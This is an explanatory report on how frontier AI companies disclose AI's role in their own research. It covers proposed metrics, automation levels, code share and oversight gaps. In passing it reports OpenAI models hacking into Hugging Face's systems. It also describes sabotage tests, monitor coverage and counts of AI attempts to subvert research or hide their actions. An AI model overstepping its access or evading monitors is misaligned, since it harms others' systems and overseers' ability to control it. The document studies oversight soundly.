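# Public disclosure by frontier AI companies: what a common industry dashboard would need to report

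## What outsiders can see of the work inside AI companies

Public disclosure by frontier AI companies is the release, voluntary or legally required, of information about the most capable AI models and how companies build them. Frontier developers, the companies that train such models, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. When one of them releases a model, it usually publishes a long account of what the model can do and which risks its tests found. It publishes far less about the months of work that came before. This gap matters more now that AI systems do a large part of the work, and during 2026 researchers, company staff and some executives pressed for regular public information about that work.

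### Between one model and the next

A new model begins as a very large network of numbers. In a process called training, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the network responds well. Training uses enormous amounts of compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI models. Because compute is expensive and limited, much of the work between two models consists of small-scale tests to find out which changes to include in the next big training run.

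Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides AI development into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) came out of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held with company researchers, officials and academics. It makes a similar distinction between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide how to allocate compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs and assemble data. Developing an idea usually takes both kinds of work. For example, someone suspects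 that a different mix of data would improve the model's mathematics, an engineer trains a few small models to test this, and someone then judges whether the improvement is real and worth a larger share of the compute.

Until about 2025 AI played a small part in this work. Staff asked a chatbot for a few lines of code and pasted the answer into their own files. Then they began using agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and files. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. By mid-2026 Anthropic's agents were handing hours of work to other agents. This became possible because the length of task a model can finish alone rose steeply. Favaro and Clark cite measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models and rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a person would need to do it.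 In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete tasks of about four minutes. Two years later its best model could complete twelve-hour tasks, though only half the time.

The work also suits agents, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and much of that requires patience and has a clear test of success. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's model, with little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours; a person would have needed two or three days. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. People still chose most of the problems and decided which results to trust, but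 they could no longer comfortably read everything Claude produced, and human code review had become a bottleneck.

AI research automation is the general term for using AI to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI models. Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn do the same. Writers use the phrase loosely, which causes confusion. Favaro and Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and in June they wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei meant AI's growing role in building the next generation of models, which would meet Favaro and Clark's definition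 only once people had no role left.

### Documents about models and disclosure about work

AI companies usually publish three kinds of document, none of which was designed to show the work inside the company. A system card reports how the company tested a particular model and what the tests found. A safety framework is a standing policy that names the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and the precautions each would trigger. A risk report is a periodic assessment of how much danger the company's models pose and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic wants US law to require all three from the largest developers, with a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

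Operational disclosure covers how a company builds and supervises its models, rather than what a finished model can do. A system card may include a model's score on a set of programming problems, but it will not normally include how many copies of the previous model were writing training code for the new one, or whether anybody checked that code.

System cards contain a little information about companies' internal operations. For example, Anthropic described the method of a staff survey on productivity in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. But the timing of such disclosures depends on when a company releases a model, and nothing obliges the company to repeat the measurement in the next system card.

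Outsiders cannot work the answer out from benchmarks either, the standard tests on which companies compare their models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, and may miss the consequences, such as whether human oversight keeps up. According to Toner and colleagues, benchmarks are repeatable and give early warning, since a model can do a task before a company relies on it. They add that figures from inside a company come later and are harder to collect consistently, but describe real use.

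Such figures were "patchy" at the start of 2026, according to the workshop report, and Toner and colleagues give reasons that still apply. Collecting the figures takes effort, and companies have little incentive to do it. Competitors could learn from some of the figures how a company works. A company may also choose the figures that support the story it wants to tell investors.

### Why the process matters to outsiders

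Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before any public release. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output, for example, marks separate dates for when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. Between internal deployment and release, the most capable system in existence may be helping to build its successor while outsiders judge the state of AI by an older one. Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and public models among the easiest indicators to collect. They also warn that faster research would tend to widen this gap, and that a very large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate in the world.

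Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the gap already distorts what outsiders see. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) that METR had examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was highly uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Data that includes the unreleased models contradicts that reading. This evidence covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted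 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

Governments need this information too. Favaro and Clark note that any credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it and what lifts it, and that a trigger depends on reliable measurement. They add that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Without information from inside the companies, a government could learn that a threshold had been crossed only when the consequences appeared.

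The figures may do little to settle the debate over how far AI will automate AI research. Participants in the Georgetown workshop fell roughly into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards full automation and the other an early plateau, and the camps started from different assumptions about how AI research works. Both could cite the same number as support. If AI writes four-fifths of a company's code, one reader may conclude that full automation is close, and another that AI has taken over only the easy part while people still do the hard part, choosing what to work on. Disclosure therefore probably won't end the argument about the future, but that is a much weaker reason to keep the public from knowing what AI does inside these companies now.

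### How the demand grew, 2024 to 2026

Early proposals were for transparency in general. In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, jointly argued in TIME for more openness about frontier development. Anthropic also mostly backed transparency laws in those years. The first statutes followed, but Toner and colleagues found that these laws did little to reveal how far AI had automated AI research. By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observed that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he called for mandatory outside testing. *When AI builds itself* appeared the same month and included figures that Anthropic had not previously published.

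In late July, employees of the frontier companies issued a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced it in full and counted 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. One early tally, which used staff totals from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

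The signatories agreed on less than one might assume from their number. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he believed a plan was better than a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, preferred that the companies design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The statement contains no request for published figures, but Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued in a personal comment for starting with stronger transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because democratic decisions are impossible without that information.

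The US government was meanwhile working largely out of view. In early August, the White House met with the leading companies to clarify how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

Most of the disclosures came in September. Early in the month, OpenAI published an update on its efforts to automate research, saying it had paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build itself. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents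 might do with greater abilities. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that current models offered plenty to study and researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

The essay sets out three steps. First, every frontier company would admit third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations given access to its models or data to assess them. They would work inside the company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks, and would report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this first step immediately and promised evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on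 common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported pacing, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he expected research to continue much as before, with companies holding new capabilities back from the public. Pacing of that kind would lengthen internal deployment and let outsiders see less. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and noted that the plan's author ran the company then winning the race.

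Anthropic's measurements followed on 17 September and covered how much of its research Claude leads, how many agents work at once, how the company monitors them, and what share of compute goes to safety. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that the stated purpose was to reduce the gap between what the companies know about their own development work and what the public knows. Karpf's point about interest applies here too, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and publishing how much research Claude can lead also advertises Claude.

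### A common dashboard, and whether one exists

A common dashboard would be a fixed set of measurements that all frontier developers publish on the same schedule, using the same definitions. It would cover how much research AI does, how many agents run at once, how companies review the agents' work, what goes wrong, and how companies divide their compute. Regular publication matters as much as the choice of measurements, because readers need a series of figures to see how fast a company is moving.

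The disclosures of mid-September could not be compared directly because OpenAI reported on incidents and Anthropic on automation. On 16 September, OpenAI described six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised regular reports of that kind. Anthropic released its figures the next day and promised to keep publishing its measures, as CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported. Scripps News reported that week that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed. Anthropic did share its methods in the hope that other companies would adopt them, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

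The companies came closest to a cross-company agreement on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The findings go to the board committee, and published accounts mention no shared figures for the public. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it prescribes no single method of testing. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, so common measurements could still follow.

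As of early December 2026, no common dashboard appears to exist, but the need for shared measurements has grown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic, and proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies subject to the same speed limit would need to measure speed in the same way.

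## The measurements that have been proposed

Four sets of measurements published in 2026 together contain most of what a common dashboard might include. Outside researchers wrote the first two. In March, Chan and colleagues, most of them connected with the research group GovAI, proposed 14 metrics. In April, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) listed questions that companies should answer about the models they use themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a set in September, with results.

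### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues are concerned with oversight as well as speed. In their sense, people oversee AI research to the extent that they understand what is going on and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much of this the research needs. The oversight gap is the difference between what it needs and what it gets:

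oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is a separate term for the expertise, staff time and tools that a company could use for oversight. A company with plenty of capacity can still achieve little oversight, because thorough review takes time and money or because nobody makes the effort.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap. If agents write the code for experiments, researchers have more time to review it. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Better models may make fewer mistakes than people do. But agents also produce far more code and experiments in a day, and researchers who have stopped writing code may no longer know it well enough to spot errors. A company might employ fewer researchers, or use the time it saves to make models more capable. Faster progress also makes the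 decision to train the next model more consequential, since that model could bring a much larger jump in ability than a new model does today. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects will be larger, and propose measuring both kinds.

Oversight has no unit, so nobody can calculate the gap by subtraction. A company can observe the errors that result from the gap because its reviewers missed them. The most direct measure in the framework is therefore the share of AI-produced work later found to have defects, grouped by how much review the work received. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the work probably needs more oversight.

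### Fourteen metrics, read together

Five of the metrics come from experiments. A company would test how well its models do research tasks, such as reproducing the results of a published paper, and would compare the performance of AI alone, people alone, and mixed teams. It would test its safeguards by instructing a model to sabotage experiments or plant hidden weaknesses in code, then counting how often its checks catch the model. It would also test how readily models misbehave without such instructions. Finally, it would track compute efficiency, meaning how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same score.

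Two more proposed measurements come from surveys. In the first, researchers would estimate how much AI speeds up each kind of task. In the second, the people involved in a major decision, such as launching a training run, would record what part AI played, which could range from supplying some analysis to making a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. The company could add these questions to the existing sign-off for such decisions.

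The company would collect three operational metrics as the work happens. Software would log how researchers divide their time, and a shift from writing code to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The company would also keep records of defects. Finally, it would count the times an AI system actually tried to subvert research, by sabotaging an experiment or hiding what it had done, and note whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

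The four organisational metrics are mostly record-keeping: the number of researchers on each team and how widely their performance varies; how the company divides compute between training, experiments, internal use and customers; compute's share of all research spending; and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

None of these numbers means much alone. For example, compute's share of research spending should rise as AI takes over work from paid staff. But if a company spends $6 billion of a $10 billion research budget on compute, and the next year spends $3 billion more on compute and the same on everything else, the share rises from 60% to 69%. It rises even though AI has replaced nobody and the extra money may have gone on one very large training run. The breakdown of compute would show whether the growth was in training or in running models for the company's own staff.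 Comparing internal use with use by customers would then help distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

Chan and colleagues give an example about safety. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions could be harmless if the AI is reliable, and more defects could be tolerable if they occur only in unimportant code. But if both rise together, error-prone work may be reaching the decisions that matter most. Incident counts also need to be read alongside other measurements. A low count could mean that models behave well or that the company fails to notice when they don't, and the sabotage experiments give some indication of which is true. A permission list records only the official rules, while the survey of decisions might show that human approval has become a formality.

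Chan and colleagues acknowledge a timing problem that combining metrics does not solve. Many of the metrics record automation that has already happened. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, the metrics would show near-total automation even though that one human task still held back progress. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

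The framework is mainly advice about what to track and sets no common reporting interval. Companies would begin with the metrics that are cheaper to collect. Governments would collect some of the more sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Outside organisations would estimate staff numbers and compute from public sources.

### A report every 90 days

Charnock and colleagues are more specific about the form and timing of a report. They want evidence that companies use models safely on "privileged tasks", which shape a company's research and infrastructure. These include AI research, generating training data, testing models and maintaining core systems. Earlier writers counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody but its developer could use it. Charnock and colleagues drop that condition because a model that helps build its successor raises much the same questions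 about autonomy and control whether or not the public can use it. Under the narrower definition, a company could stop reporting on a model as soon as it was released, even if the company kept using it for the same internal work.

Their table contains 15 questions in four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests relevant to AI research, where their abilities differ, and what share of the compute for running models inside the company they use.
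- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the code and steps that produce a new model) human experts review.
- Safety mitigations: which safeguards exist, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misbehaviour.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, what rules staff follow, what behaviour it monitors and how it would respond, how it updates its practices, and who has access.

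Answering every question would burden companies, so Charnock and colleagues name four priorities. They propose that a company first disclose which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond to them; broadly how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones; what safeguards it has in place; and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

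They chose these items for high benefit at little burden, and they argue for them largely by pointing to what companies already do or are required to do. For instance, signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already report serious incidents, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents. That makes the list easy to adopt, but it would measure little because only the item on human review calls for a number. A company could answer the other three in much the same general words every quarter, and readers would struggle to tell whether anything had changed. The review figure is the most useful of the four for a dashboard, because errors or sabotage in the training pipeline could carry over into the next model, and a falling share of expert review could be a sign of a widening oversight gap.

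Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A company that reported on 1 March and first let a model generate training data for its successor in April would have to report again in April rather than at the end of May. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, and California law already requires quarterly summaries, but fixed dates alone would let important changes go unreported for weeks. Requiring reports on significant changes avoids that delay but leaves the company to judge what is significant.

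Charnock and colleagues leave the definition open but point to a proposal by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under that proposal, a company would report whenever something invalidated its published safety case, the reasoned argument that its use of a system is safe enough. The report's depth would depend on how much capability or risk had grown, so after a quarter with little change a company might mostly reaffirm the old case. Charnock and colleagues would also require reports on new privileged uses, even where the company thought the old case still covered them. They concede that changes may be so frequent that companies rush their reports or do them badly.

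A company could report all this in its system cards or in a separate periodic report. Adding a section to a system card takes less work because the document already exists, and the section can focus on how internal models contributed to the one being released. But research that leads to no particular release might never appear, and a company that stopped publishing system cards would stop reporting altogether. Charnock and colleagues prefer the separate report, with a summary for the public and more detail for regulators and trusted evaluators. A common dashboard would probably need separate reports too, because companies release models on different dates and the figures in their system cards would rarely cover the same period.

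### What the companies chose to measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is a snapshot of how the company's researchers use coding agents. It reports how much researchers use the agents, how many researchers run several at once, and how the agents' total running time compares with human working hours. It also reports the amount of code, the number of experiments, the kinds of work researchers hand over, how often agents succeed, and how often a person has to step in. OpenAI counted posts in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, since fewer posts may mean that researchers now ask an agent instead. The last part shows how compute moved between models after the company restricted some of its training in the summer.

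OpenAI's snapshot is for the public. OpenAI argued that companies should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, but it set no date for its next snapshot. It described its methods as preliminary and warned that overall progress will probably lag behind measures such as the amount of code, because research has many bottlenecks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed eleven days later and covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the division of compute. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists three variables for measuring oversight. Coverage is the share of agent activity that passes through a monitoring system, review latency is the time between an action and its review, and the escalation rate is the share of actions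 that monitoring blocks or sends for further review. Anthropic's promised regular updates are meant for governments, outside researchers and the public, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Embedded evaluators from several organisations are also to monitor the figures, whereas OpenAI's snapshot includes no such outside check.

OpenAI and Anthropic both borrowed from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into the six categories, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Anthropic used a scale of automation levels from AL0 to AL5. At AL3 AI works closely with a person, at AL4 it leads under supervision, and at AL5 it is fully autonomous. The results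 are not comparable despite the shared source, because OpenAI's figures describe what agents work on and Anthropic's describe how independently they do it.

Anthropic hopes other companies will adopt its methods. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

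### Where the packages differ

| | Chan and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Research tests, staff surveys, time logs, headcount, compute's share of spending | Tasks given to models; how long they run unsteered | Share of research work at each level of AI independence | Agent hours against human hours; code and experiments; task types and success rates |
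| Concurrency | No count of agents | No count; number of active deployments ranked low | Agents running at once | Researchers running several agents at once |
| Review | Defects by level of review, sabotage tests, time spent reviewing, permissions | Share of pipeline changes that experts review; safeguards and how the company tests them | Coverage, latency, escalation rate | How often people step in during a task |
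| Incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to subvert research | Behaviours monitored and planned responses | Blocked and escalated actions | Effects of one incident on training; other cases in separate reports |
| Compute | Division among research activities and customers | Share of internal running that goes to internal models | Share for safety work | Shifts between models after new restrictions |
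| Audience | Varies by metric; governments receive some in confidence | Public summary; details for evaluators and regulators | Public, governments, outside researchers | Public |
| Schedule | No common interval | Every 90 days or on significant change | Regular | No fixed date |

The proposals differ most plainly from what the companies disclosed on concurrency, or how many agents run at once. Both companies published counts of agent activity, but neither proposal makes such counts a priority. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments, how long each had been running and how long its tasks were, but ranked all of these below what the models do, how much autonomy they have and how the company monitors them. Chan and colleagues don't include a count of agents either, and the closest measure in their framework is the compute used to run models internally.

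The two sides may not be counting the same thing, since a single deployment of a model could involve thousands of agents. Their purposes also differ. For a judgement about safety, one poorly supervised agent with access to the training pipeline matters more than a thousand agents tidying spreadsheets. OpenAI wanted to show how quickly research work was changing, and Anthropic published its count alongside figures on monitoring, where the size of the workload matters. Companies can also collect counts fairly easily from their own systems. The low ranking makes sense for a single report but less sense for a series, because more agents produce more work to check. If the number of agents doubles while reviewers and tools stay the same, the oversight gap may be growing, so the count belongs on a dashboard next to the review figures.

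The packages also define review differently. Charnock and colleagues ask what human experts examine. Anthropic's coverage figure counts activity that passes through a monitoring system, so a company could report complete coverage even if no person ever read a change to its training code. OpenAI's intervention rate counts how often an agent needed a person's help to finish a task, which reflects the agent's ability more than safety. None of these figures shows how many defects reviewers missed, which is the information Chan and colleagues most want.

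Only Chan and colleagues propose a regular count of actual incidents. The table by Charnock and colleagues covers what a company watches for and what it would do, although elsewhere they recommend disclosing recent incidents. The number of actions that Anthropic's monitoring blocks is a poor substitute for an incident count, because a monitor can block harmless actions and miss serious ones. OpenAI's separate incident reports contain more detail, but the handful of cases they describe does not give a rate.

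All four packages cover compute, but for different purposes. Chan and colleagues look for a shift in compute towards internal use as a sign of automation. Their breakdown doesn't list safety separately, though safety's share is the figure Anthropic published. OpenAI examined whether restricting one model frees compute for others. Charnock and colleagues want to know how much of the compute used to run models internally goes to internal rather than public models, as a clue to what the internal models can do. That comparison fits awkwardly with their own definition, which also counts a public model as internal if it does privileged work.

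The four packages are most alike on automation, since all are meant to measure what AI does in real research, but they use different units. OpenAI compares agent hours with human hours, so its figure would rise if agents merely became slower. Anthropic measures the share of work that AI leads, which would not rise for that reason.

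## How much of the research is done by AI

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with a person. Mint reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The figures come from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Each figure is an automation share, the fraction of a company's AI research work that AI performs at or above a stated level of independence. To interpret an automation share, readers need to know what the levels mean and how the company counted the work.

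### Epoch AI's task list and scale

The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Forecasters of AI progress tend to extend trends that are easy to measure, such as growth in compute, and Epoch AI wanted a measure closer to the research. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. But its tasks for computer research scientists, the nearest match for an AI researcher, are so broad that the first one listed could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of tasks for frontier companies, drawing on earlier literature and brainstorming.

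The list has six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, a team that wants to try a different mix of training data decides that the idea deserves time and compute, designs an experiment, builds the dataset and code, runs the training, analyses the results and communicates them to colleagues. Each category contains narrower groups of tasks. "Run" covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of computers working, and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI split a task further if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also went into more detail on tasks that call for judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because experts disagree about them.

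The table below shows the scale Epoch AI used to rate each task. The last column applies the scale to one job, repairing a crashed training run.

| Level | Epoch AI's term | Division of work | A crashed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer finds and fixes the fault alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, but the work is done as before | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
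| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI suggests fixes, and the engineer checks and tries them |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI searches the logs and writes a fix, with the engineer choosing each step |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to get the run working again, then approves the repair |
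| AL5 | Autonomous | Little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs it and restarts the run |

Epoch AI called its own ratings quite subjective and invited corrections. It also warned that a list of what human researchers do now could be irrelevant if AI systems come to do research differently. For instance, they may not need to write memos to one another if they share information in some other way.

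Anthropic adopted the scale but describes the top level more strictly than Epoch AI, which allows a little human involvement. In Anthropic's version, AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. If one human approval is enough to keep a task at AL4, the share at AL5 could stay at zero for a long time while people did less and less of the work.

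### From work records to a percentage

Epoch AI rated kinds of task, whereas Anthropic wanted to know how its own staff and models had actually worked. It began with internal records, including documents and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. To turn records like these into a percentage, a company has to identify separate pieces of work, grade each one from AL0 to AL5, and give each a weight, such as one per task or one per hour. The share at AL4 is then

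share at AL4 or above = weight of work graded AL4 or AL5 ÷ weight of all graded work

Anthropic's own models did the grading, so the result depends on outside checks of how well they grade.

People still ran most of the research counted in the figure of more than 90%. That figure includes the 26% that Claude led, so between 64% and 74% of the work was at AL3, where AI did large parts of a task but a person directed it closely and made the decisions.

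Records of this kind probably capture some types of work better than others. An agent that posts its progress leaves a long record, but a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about whether an experiment is worth running may leave none. If Anthropic did not correct for this, the index could understate the work people do in their heads or in conversation, which probably includes much of the decision-making.

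The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect steady progress, because work is counted only once it reaches the AL4 threshold. Suppose that in February a quarter of the work fell just short of AL4 because Claude could do nearly all of it but still needed a person to choose a few of the steps. A modest improvement would then move all of that work to AL4. To distinguish this from a large improvement in ability, readers would need the share of work at every level in each period.

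A change in staff habits can also raise the share. An engineer who comes to trust Claude may stop directing each step and look only at the finished result. The task then moves from AL3 to AL4 even though the model is the same. The index should count this change in who does the work, but it may also mean less oversight. To show both, a company could also report how much checking the AI-led work received.

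### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' work into Epoch AI's categories and measured it in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads or writes. It found that the agents' token use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Writing code for research and infrastructure made up most of the activity in January and kept growing, but technical help and monitoring runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

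Other evidence from OpenAI also points to growth in technical help from AI. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions.

The planning figure is harder to interpret because decisions take few words. An agent might need one sentence to recommend dropping an experiment and thousands of lines of code to carry out the alternative. Planning would therefore be a small fraction of tokens even if agents made most of the decisions. OpenAI also did not compare agents' tokens with the work people did in each category, so its chart shows how agents' activity is divided among the categories but not how much of any part of research is automated.

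OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Models may be able to do more of this than they do now. In Anthropic tests summarised by gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. However, choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing a research team's direction.

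OpenAI also measured whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of sessions from January to July and grouped the tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose in several of the groups. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

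A success rate alone can mislead readers about how independently agents work. If agents complete 60 of 100 long tasks and a person steps in during 35 of those 60, the success rate is 60%, but the agents completed only 25 tasks unaided. Counting interventions doesn't show how much help each one gave, which may range from answering a quick question to rescuing a failed approach. Epoch AI's scale allows some intervention at AL4, where a person corrects the AI's course. A task completed without intervention may still fall short of AL5, because a researcher chose it and decided whether to use the result.

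OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. This makes the success rate more reliable for tasks with a clear result, such as whether a program runs, but probably excludes much of the open-ended work where people matter most. The mix of tasks also changed during the year as researchers delegated longer and higher-level work. If they delegate harder problems as agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement, even among tasks of similar length.

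OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could be at AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely the human directs it. The company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would also work under human supervision.

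### Code share

The most widely quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The figure had been above 80% in May. A company can easily compute this share every month from its code records, but it is a weak measure of how much research AI does.

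The share of code written by AI can overstate how much AI speeds up research, partly because lines of code vary in value. In October 2025 Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A researcher might now ask for an elaborate chart or a single-use tool that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic's account of its own work in August 2026 fits this guess. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's main codebases. Anthropic nevertheless did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

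AI-written code also tends to be longer. Suppose a program has ten functions of similar difficulty, AI writes eight of them, and AI uses twice as many lines per function as a person. AI has then written 80% of the functions but 89% of the lines.

The code share also doesn't measure who directed the work. Code that Claude wrote while an engineer dictated every step counts the same as code it wrote after a one-line request. At Anthropic, the code share can rise by at most ten more percentage points, whereas the share of research that Claude leads could still almost quadruple. A dashboard could keep the code share as a supporting figure, mainly because older data exist for comparison, but readers would learn little about the rest of the research from a code share near 100%.

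### Asking the staff

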